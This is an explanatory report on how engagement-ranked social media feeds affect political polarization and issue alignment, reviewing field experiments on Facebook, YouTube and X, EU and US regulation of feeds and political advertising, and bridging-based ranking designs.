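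Social pressure can also make people more consistent. Coppock and Green asked people whether they generally wanted a larger or smaller government, and then whether they wanted the government to spend more on education. Between a quarter and a third contradicted themselves. Coppock and Green pointed this out to a random half of them, and then asked about five other kinds of spending. Among those who wanted a smaller government, being told of the contradiction lowered support for spending by 0.17 points on a scale from -1 to 1, and by 0.15 points when the experiment was repeated. Too few people had wanted a larger government but opposed more education spending to give a clear result.

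Coppock and Green suggest that this is how elites come to hold consistent opinions, since party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticize them whenever they deviate. The Complexity Science Hub describes a theory of belief networks that similarly assumes people's discomfort depends on how much attention they pay to their inconsistencies.

### What this means for bundled messages

The articles about railways and taxes don't test the geometric model's claim about bundles, because each took a position on only one topic. The lack of spillover could still fit the model, in which a single-issue message weakens both sides' opinions on the other issues and so leaves the average on those issues unchanged if the two sides are balanced. The shift on the articles' own topics is harder to reconcile with the model, because in a balanced population, recoil by opponents should have cancelled the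 gains among supporters.

The model's distinctive claim is that people judge a bundled message as a whole, which is why an advertisement for stricter gun laws and stricter climate policy turns Ben against both. If he weighs each argument separately, as the experiments on information suggest, he moves a little towards both positions, and the advertisement does not align the two issues. If he takes the combination as a sign of which party sent the message, his reaction depends on whether that party is his own.

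An experiment could tell these possibilities apart by recruiting people with mixed views like Ben's and randomly assigning them to see the gun argument alone, both arguments together, or both with a party's name attached. None of the experiments described here made this comparison. If the geometric model is right, the gun argument alone should raise Ben's support for gun laws, and adding the climate argument should lower it, even without a party's name.

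## What experiments on real feeds found

A survey experiment usually shows each person one or two messages, but a social media feed shows far more. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that users of X saw an average of 158 posts a day, almost a third of them about politics or social issues.

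Most large platforms order these posts by *engagement ranking*. Software predicts how likely a user is to click on, reply to or keep watching each post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions first. In the recommender models, showing people whatever they like can eventually separate them into camps. To find out whether ranking does this to real people, researchers have changed what randomly chosen users see, for a few minutes to three months, and then asked about their opinions.

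### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Outside academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest trials together around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

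Users taken off the ranked feed did not differ significantly from those who kept it in issue polarization, affective polarization or political knowledge. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes the conclusion by Guess and colleagues that the findings "rule out even modest effects" of ranking on polarization "in individuals". The team also removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, and Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, reports that this had no detectable effect on opinions either.

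Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but changed its ranking. They studied 23,377 US users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For a random half, Facebook moved down everything from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. On a typical day, users with an unchanged feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Users with the changed feed saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, with their share rising from 26 to 36 percent, while the share from the opposing side rose from 21 to 28 percent.

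In surveys after the election, the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures, including affective polarization and ideological extremity. The estimated effect on seven of them was at most 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. The eighth, how consistently people voted and judged candidates along ideological lines, rose by an estimated 0.056 standard deviations. Even on this measure, the researchers could rule out an effect as large as 0.12.

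One of the seven measures, how consistently a person's positions on issues fit one ideology, is closer to issue alignment than anything measured in the other trials. It is related to the correlation between issues but not identical to it. Suppose party accounts for half the variance in each opinion, so that two issues have a correlation of 0.5. If people's consistency then changed by 0.1 standard deviations, about the most the data allow, the correlation would stay between 0.45 and 0.55. Three months with fewer like-minded posts therefore probably did little to align or separate people's opinions on different issues.

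The change may have been too small to have an effect. For the median Facebook user, only about 7 percent of posts were about politics. The users with the changed feed saw about 50 fewer like-minded posts a day, but if that share applies here, only three or four of those were political. They also reacted more often to the like-minded posts that remained. Nyhan and colleagues add that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. Increasing it might polarize people even if reducing it doesn't make them less polarized.

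### Facebook's emergency changes

After the election, while the trials were still running, Facebook made a series of temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not taken these changes into account. *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original team. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

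The random assignment is still valid despite this criticism, because chance decided who kept the ranked feed. But for part of the trial, Facebook ranked that feed more cautiously than usual. If its ordinary ranking polarizes people more, the trial understated the effect. Bagchi and colleagues were mainly concerned with exposure to misinformation, however, and their objection is not evidence that the ordinary ranking polarizes anyone. The objection matters less for the trial by Nyhan and colleagues, in which both groups had ranked feeds, although that trial also covered an unusual few months.

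### Five videos on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site so they wouldn't have to depend on a platform. It looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. After watching a first video, each person chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version.

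The researchers ran one experiment on gun control in June 2021 and two on the minimum wage in April 2022. The final samples had 1,650, 1,679 and 2,715 people. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers combined each person's answers to several questions about the policy in the videos into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives' share of liberal videos was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations, and liberals' share was 6 points higher. Opinions barely moved. Only two effects on the policy score were distinguishable from chance, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

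The design could detect persuasion. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. A fourth experiment, in May 2024, assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. It made no difference whether the videos became more extreme.

Each experiment covered a single issue, so none could detect issue alignment. The effects of years of viewing are also hard to infer from 23 minutes. In the geometric model with a step size of 0.01, five videos divide the tangent of the angle between a person and a repeated message by only 1.05, while one video a day for a year divides it by about 38, assuming that opinions don't drift back between videos. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of long exposure, but point out that 23 minutes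 is long for persuasion research. In comparable experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments found strong effects.

### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds according to how hostile the posts were, regardless of which side they came from. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 US election campaign, between 7 July and 14 August. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* appeared in *Science* in 2025.

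Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of them, as about one post in ten did. Participants saw their ordinary feed for three days, and then the extension changed it for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from the user's own political side.

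People then rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 | -2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | -2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | -5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | -3.7 | +4.4 |

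All these differences are relative to people whose feeds the extension left unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect in the first row to about three years of the long-run rise in affective polarization in the United States. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the effect of fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

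The extra hostile posts came from people's own side, so people weren't recoiling from opposing messages when they grew colder towards the other party. But the study didn't measure opinions on policy, so it can't show whether they became more extreme or more aligned.

The size of the change may help explain why this experiment affected feelings and the Facebook trial by Nyhan and colleagues did not. At baseline, people on X saw about 17 hostile posts a day, and the extension removed about 15 of them. In the Facebook trial, people saw only 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day. The studies also differ in platform, year and definition of hostility, and any of these could have contributed to the different results.

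### Switching X's ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in summer 2023, when users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 US users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. Because 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, the study measured the effects of both switching ranking on and switching it off.

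| Effect in standard deviations | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | -0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes in one index | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

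The five nonzero effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none of the effects in the second column are. People who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

These people moved to the right on average, but that can happen without polarization. If everyone moves 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, the distances between them and the correlations between issues stay the same. But suppose two equal groups start one standard deviation apart and only the right-hand group moves. It has to move 0.24 standard deviations to the right to shift the overall average by 0.12, and the gap between the groups grows to 1.24.

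There are signs that this happened. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If the same people moved right on policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine, their opinions on these subjects may also have become more closely linked. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. They also combined the questions into a single left-right index and did not report how strongly the answers correlate.

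The lean to the right matches the posts people saw. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 20 percent more conservative posts and 3 percent more liberal ones. It also contained 27 percent more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organizations.

The accounts people followed may explain why switching ranking off did not reverse the change. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, whose posts they still saw after turning ranking off. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

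If this explanation is right, the 2020 trials could not have detected such an effect, because they switched ranking off for people who already used it. But people who had chosen the chronological feed might also react differently from those who had kept the default. Those who had chosen it were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. The difference between the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, but unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to the difference.

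### Posts that provoke replies

People on X respond to posts they object to as well as posts they like, whereas recommender models usually assume that people respond to what they like. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values of 715 US users with the posts in their feeds in September and October 2024. The researchers did not change anyone's feed or measure changes in opinion.

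The researchers looked at 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. For each user, they compared how important the user considered each value with how strongly X's ranking favoured posts that expressed it. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and -1 if they are reversed. They did the same for the posts that users liked, reposted and replied to.

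| Average match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts favoured by ranking | -0.23 | -0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | -0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that matched their values reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.30 in both parties. Ranking then selected posts that matched less well, particularly for Democrats. A second study found the same difference between the parties, although the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04.

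Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes would see more of them, and arguing with those would bring still more. The evidence for this loop is thin, because the researchers had values data for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If replies made up the reported 6.8 percent of these, there were only about 65. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein also said that there might simply be more right-wing content on X.

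X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed in a post that angry replies had led people to see more of the content that angered them. He said that this was no longer true, and that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, which cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. The study's data come from well before that change.

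How such a feed affects opinions depends on whether people recoil from opposing arguments. In the geometric model, posts that people hate would polarize them as much as posts they love. If people move slightly towards opposing arguments, as they did in most survey experiments, the same feed could moderate their opinions but still make them dislike the other side more. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an earlier audit of Twitter, found that the political tweets that ranking selected tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side, and that users were less likely to want them.

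### What the studies measured

None of these studies reports how strongly opinions on different issues correlate, so none directly tests whether ranking causes issue alignment.

| Study | Platform, people and length | Change to the feed | Opinions on issues | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, consenting US users, 3 months in 2020 | Chronological instead of ranked | No significant change in issue polarization | No significant change |
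| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 23,377 people, 3 months in 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | Ideological consistency across issues changed by at most 0.03 s.d. | Changed by at most 0.03 s.d. |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube, 8,883 people recruited, about 23 minutes, 2021 to 2024 | More recommendations from one side | One issue per experiment; mostly no effect, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | No consistent change |
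| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 1,256 people, 7 days in 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | Not measured | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder, out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 4,965 people, 7 weeks in 2023 | Ranking on or off | Several subjects in one index; 0.12 s.d. more conservative when switched on | No detectable change |
| Epstein and colleagues | X, 715 people, observed in 2024 | None | Not measured | Not measured |

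### What trials of individual users can miss

A trial can find no effect even if ranking has a large effect on society, partly because trials are short. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham compares the Meta trials' effects on affective polarization, which were below 0.03 standard deviations, with a nationwide increase of 1.1 standard deviations. If ranking had caused half of this increase at an even pace over ten years, its effect over three months would be 0.014 standard deviations, less than the 0.019 that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect. Cunningham concludes that the trials were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to polarization, though he sees other reasons to doubt that it did.

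But effects that appear quickly need not keep growing. If every week with fewer hostile posts added another 2 degrees, the total would exceed the thermometer's whole range within a year, so the effect must level off or fade. Piccardi and colleagues ran their last survey the day after the experiment, so they can't tell how long the effect lasted.

The trials also changed feeds for individuals, not for the whole platform. A simple equation shows what this leaves out:

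$$y_i=\beta\,T_i+\gamma\,\bar T+e_i$$

Here $y_i$ measures how polarized person $i$ is, $T_i$ is 1 if that person has a ranked feed and 0 otherwise, $\bar T$ is the share of all users who have one, and $e_i$ stands for everything else. The number $\beta$ is the effect of a person's own feed, and $\gamma$ is the effect of other people's feeds, which could reach the person through what others post or through friends whose opinions have changed.

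In a trial, people with and without ranking use the same platform at the same time, so $\bar T$ is the same for both groups. Comparing the groups therefore measures only $\beta$, whereas abolishing ranking for everyone would remove both effects. If $\beta$ were 0.02 and $\gamma$ were 0.2, a trial would find an effect of 0.02 even though ranking as a whole accounted for 0.22. The trial by Nyhan and colleagues included about one in 10,000 of Facebook's monthly US users, far too few to change what everyone else posted. The trials don't measure $\gamma$, which could be zero or negative.

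Ranking may change what people write, which is one reason to expect a positive $\gamma$. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes ranking as a selection environment. Some messages get more attention than others, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes. Users with a chronological feed would see the changed supply too. Clementson writes about misinformation, but the same argument applies to divisive posts.

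Some evidence suggests that divisive posts are rewarded with engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports that posts about the opposing political side were particularly effective at attracting comments and reactions, especially angry ones. Facebook had changed its ranking to give more weight to these responses. However, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Users there may be rewarded for writing about politics rather than for being hostile. Neither finding shows that people changed what they posted in response. Testing that would require changing the ranking for whole communities and tracking what their members write.

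In the recommender model, the catalogue of posts limits how many camps can form, so the supply of posts affects issue alignment. If writers found that posts taking one party's side on both guns and the climate spread further, they might stop writing about either issue alone. Even a recommender that gave every user their favourite post would then sort people into two camps that disagreed about both issues.

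## Laws and ranking designs meant to limit polarization

Legislators have regulated feeds and advertisements mainly to protect privacy, elections and children's mental health, not to keep opinions on different issues from becoming correlated. Some of these rules are still relevant to polarization because they limit who may receive a tailored message or how a platform may order posts. Researchers have designed rankings specifically to reduce polarization and tested several on real feeds.

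### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online platforms that serve users in the European Union. Five of its articles relate to persuasion, and three of these cover only very large platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Platforms | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | All but small companies | Label advertisements, name the sponsor, and don't target by profiling that uses sensitive data |
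| 27 | All but small companies | Explain the recommender's main criteria, and let users switch if there are several rankings |
| 34 | Very large | Assess risks every year, including risks to civic discourse and elections |
| 35 | Very large | Reduce those risks, for example by changing the recommender |
| 38 | Very large | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

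Profiling means analysing personal data automatically to predict things about someone, such as their interests. The advertising ban covers profiles that use "special categories of sensitive data", in the words of the European Parliament's summary of the law. Under EU data protection law, these categories include political opinions and religious beliefs. A platform therefore can't show a car maker's climate advertisement only to people it has profiled as liberals, though the car maker may be able to reach many of them through less sensitive traits.

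Articles 26 and 27 otherwise mostly require disclosure. In the geometric model, disclosure leaves the update rule unchanged, so the same camps form. A label might make people more sceptical and so lower the step size η, but the camps would still form, only more slowly. If a label halved η from 1 to 0.5, people would need about 1.7 times as many messages to get equally close to their end point. A label could also backfire, because people seem most likely to recoil when they know which party a message comes from, and the sponsor's name may tell them. This last point is an inference from survey experiments on party labels, not a finding about the Act.

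Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act can force a platform to change its ranking. Platforms' risk assessments must take account of "the design of their recommender systems" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). But the Act sets no method for measuring harm to civic discourse, and each platform writes its own assessment first.

The European Commission enforces these duties. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act in how it assessed and reduced risks. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. In July the Commission had also objected to addictive features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalized recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). A third case, about scam advertisements, followed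 on 3 December. If the Commission confirms such a preliminary finding, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The rabbit hole resembles the recommender in Dean and Morgenstern's model, which repeats an item the user already leans towards. The TikTok case, however, concerns videos about sadness, isolation and body image rather than politics. The Commission could in principle bring a similar case about civic discourse under the same two articles. It would need evidence that the ranking harms political debate, and the trials on real feeds provide little evidence about issue alignment.

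### Political advertisements in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) deals specifically with political advertisements and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission, every political advertisement must now carry a label and disclose who paid for it and what it cost.

The regulation also restricts targeting. A sponsor may use personal data to choose an online audience only if the data came from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with their consent, profiling with sensitive data is illegal. Nobody may use personal data to target people who are at least a year below voting age.

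The encyclopedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* cites press reports that Google would stop serving political advertisements in the EU and that Meta would follow in October 2025, blaming the new rules. According to the article, critics think the regulation defines political advertising so broadly that it may discourage speech about abortion or domestic violence when a law on the subject is under debate. They also complained about a lack of technical guidance. The Commission published its guidelines on 8 October, two days before the rules took full effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

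The withdrawal removes far more paid political messages from the two companies' services than the regulation requires. Politicians can still post for free, and engagement ranking helps decide who sees their posts. This ranking may favour politicians who already have many followers or provoke the most reactions.

In the geometric model, limits on targeting can reduce or increase polarization, depending on which broadcast replaces the tailored messages. Dana wants stricter climate policy and Emil wants looser climate policy, but both want stricter gun laws. The inner product of their opinions starts at 0.28. Suppose the car maker shows each of them five advertisements, with η = 1.

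| What the car maker sends | Inner product of Dana and Emil afterwards |
|---|---|
| Climate advertisement to Dana, gun-law advertisement to Emil | 0.55 |
| Climate advertisement to both | -0.99 |
| Gun-law advertisement to both | Above 0.99 |

A ban on targeting rules out only the first strategy, the one that brings Dana and Emil closer together. If the car maker then broadcasts the climate advertisement, they become opponents, because a single broadcast splits people into two camps whenever their initial opinions lie on both sides of it. A ban would help more against a sender who tells each group something different to divide them. In either case, a ban would probably have little effect on real campaigns, since tailoring added less than half a point to the persuasive effect of AI conversations in the largest experiment.

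The regulation wouldn't cover this car maker anyway, because an advertisement that only aims to sell cars isn't political advertising under its definition, even if it ties the car to climate policy. The regulation therefore excludes sellers who divide people without meaning to, which is the case that motivated the geometric model.

### Feeds for minors in the United States

State legislatures have written the main American rules on ranking, and the recent ones protect minors. California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. The law defines this as any feed of users' posts that a platform selects or orders using information about the user or the user's device (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). Platforms may still show posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see, so a feed of followed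 accounts remains legal. Until 2027, the law applies only to users a platform knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, platforms must apply it to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult (Nelson, 2025, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*).

New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes effect on 25 January 2027 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). It too requires parental consent for addictive feeds. It covers services where such feeds make up at least 20 percent of user traffic (Crowell & Moring, *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features*, 2026). The act also bans notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. (Vielkind, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, 2026). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, has asked a federal judge to block the rules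 (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026).

These lawsuits depend on whether a feed counts as the platform's own expression if the software responds only to what users do. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws meant to limit how platforms moderate political content. The court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects edited compilations of other people's speech, a passage that Meta (2025) quotes in its complaint against California. The majority also wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance.

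In September 2025 the federal appeals court for California let the feed rules in SB 976, the state's addictive-feeds law, stand for the time being. Judge Nelson wrote for the court that some personalized feeds may be expressive, but that judges have to examine each one. The court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately with details about their own feeds, and on 5 August 2026 the trial judge, Davila, refused to suspend the law. He held that a feed built on predictions of engagement is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". According to Stanciuc's summary of the ruling in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), moderation is different because a decision to bar posts about self-harm involves a value judgment.

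Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila declined to pause the law while the companies appeal. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California was still defending the ruling before the appeals court in October.

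The comparison with a mirror fits badly with Dean and Morgenstern's model, in which recommendations change the interests they reflect. This mismatch doesn't settle the legal question of whether the platform expresses anything. But if, as Davila reasons, engagement ranking lacks protection because it conveys no view about content, then a ranking that promotes constructive or balanced posts does convey one. A state that ordered platforms to use such a ranking to limit polarization would probably face a stronger objection than a state that only restricted engagement ranking.

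Feed laws for minors may do little to reduce polarization, since the trials on adults suggest that turning ranking off changes little. But Gauthier and colleagues found that accounts people start following under ranking still shape their feeds once it is off. Delaying a teenager's first ranked feed might therefore matter more than letting an adult switch one off, though nobody has tested this on minors.

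### How bridging-based ranking works

*Bridging-based ranking* ranks a post higher if people on different sides of a divide approve of it. A platform sorts users into groups, or uses past behaviour to estimate where each user stands. It then predicts how much each group would approve of a post, and combines the predictions so that one group's approval isn't enough for a high score.

This invented example has two groups of equal size, supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws. The last three columns show the same posts scored in three different ways.

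| Post | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Lower of the two | Square root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on gun owners | 70% | 10% | 40 | 10 | 26 |
| Attack on gun-control activists | 10% | 64% | 37 | 10 | 25 |
| Gun owner's advice on safe storage | 35% | 30% | 32.5 | 30 | 32 |
| Notice about a council meeting | 12% | 12% | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Ranking by average approval, which is close to what engagement ranking does, puts the two attacks on top. Both bridging scores put the advice on safe storage first. The council notice ranks above the attacks on the lower-of-two score and below them on the other. So people who agree that a platform should reward common ground still have to decide how heavily to penalize one-sided posts, and whether a dull post should rank above an angry one.

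X's Community Notes, which lets users write and rate corrections to posts, avoids sorting people by party. Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, when the system was called Birdwatch. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity and $i_n$ is the note's general helpfulness. The software infers $f_u$ and $f_n$, which represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, from the ratings. Their product, a one-dimensional inner product, accounts for approval that comes only from shared views. The system publishes a note if $i_n$ is high enough.

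Suppose nine raters in ten have viewpoint +1, the rest have -1, and all are equally generous. If 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second find a note helpful, its average rating is 0.82. If 80 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second find another note helpful, its average is 0.79. The formula splits the first note's ratings into a general part of 0.50 and a partisan part of 0.40, and the second note's into 0.75 and 0.05. The second note ranks higher because its general part is larger, although fewer raters find it helpful.

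A single viewpoint number works best when people's opinions on different issues already line up. If guns and climate split people into different groups, one number can't represent both divides, and a note that is one-sided on climate could still appear to have support from both sides.

In the geometric model, a bridging post has a positive inner product with the opinions of people in both camps. Gita strongly supports stricter climate policy and Hugo strongly opposes it, but both mildly support stricter gun laws. The inner product of their opinions starts at -0.50. With η = 1, one post for stricter climate policy would lower it to -0.85, but one post for stricter gun laws would instead raise it to 0.14. Because both agree with the gun post, its effect doesn't depend on whether people recoil from posts they disagree with. Bridging is the only measure considered here with that advantage.

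Bridging has two limits in this model. If two camps have become exact opposites, no bridging post exists, because any message that attracts one camp repels the other. Real platforms could fall back on unifying subjects that the model leaves out, but the model still suggests that bridging works better before the camps have fully formed. Bridging also doesn't settle Gita and Hugo's dispute about the climate. They agree more because guns take up more of their fixed total attention.

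### A six-month trial of five designs

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest test of such rankings. The researchers recruited American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to install a browser extension that could change their feeds on all three platforms. The analysis covers 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned 2,729 of these people to unchanged feeds and the others to one of five ranking designs, three of which a panel of judges had picked in an open competition.

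| Design | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals take typically conservative positions, or the reverse |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
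| Add News | Added news on matching topics from 95 credible sources with varied politics |

Only Diverse Approval fits the strict definition of bridging, though it used predicted approval instead of actual reactions. The first two designs score a post on its wording rather than on who likes it.

Across all five designs, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100. In recent decades, the gap has grown by about that much every two and a half years. Stray and colleagues compare this result with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found after moving hostile posts down the feed. But the 2.1 degrees measures only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees comes from people cooling towards their own. Some estimates from the Facebook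 trial by Nyhan and colleagues were at least as large as the new effect, although that trial detected no change.

All five designs moved the index in the same direction, but only "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042) had statistically significant effects on their own. The trial therefore offers better support for showing people more news or less hostility than for rewarding approval across the divide, as "Diverse Approval" did, although the differences between designs may be due to chance.

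Under these designs, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so at least one platform might be able to reduce hostility without its users spending less time there. People rated their experiences on social media slightly worse, mostly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. News knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not detectably change.

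Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and gave writers no reason to post differently. Both arguments are plausible, but the trial didn't test them. Its main results also don't include opinions on policy, so they can't show whether any of the designs weakened the link between views on different issues.

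### What kind of diversity helps

Adding diversity usually means showing people posts from the other side. In the geometric model, where opposite messages have the same effect, a feed that alternates between opposite party platforms polarizes its readers as fast as a feed that shows only one. Opposing posts help only if people don't respond by moving further away from those views, and the evidence from real feeds is mixed. Republicans did move further away in the experiment by Bail and colleagues. But when Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets they disagreed with, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, according to Stray and colleagues.

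Based on the model, a different kind of diversity might limit issue alignment, namely posts that combine positions usually held by opposing parties. Suppose a feed contains party messages that are either for or against stricter rules on both guns and the climate. A conservative who defends gun rights but argues for stricter climate policy sends a message at right angles to these, since it agrees with each party on one issue. If the feed has equal numbers of party messages and mixed messages, their effects balance out and neither divide permanently dominates. But if only one message in ten is mixed, the lead of the party messages still grows by an average of 0.8 per message instead of 1, so people end up in the same two camps after about a quarter more messages.

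Challenging Stereotypes is close to this idea, and that part of the trial would be worth repeating with questions about several policies. The design's effect on hostility was too small to distinguish from zero, but that result gives little evidence about whether the design would weaken the link between opinions on different issues.

### Who decides what counts as divisive

To build a ranking that reduces polarization, someone has to choose which divide matters and which posts make it worse. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it or enforce consensus. In practice, software separated constructive from destructive conflict, and a tool that marks down moral outrage does so whether or not the outrage is justified. Two of the five designs relied on ratings from a tool by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which also helped pay for testing them.

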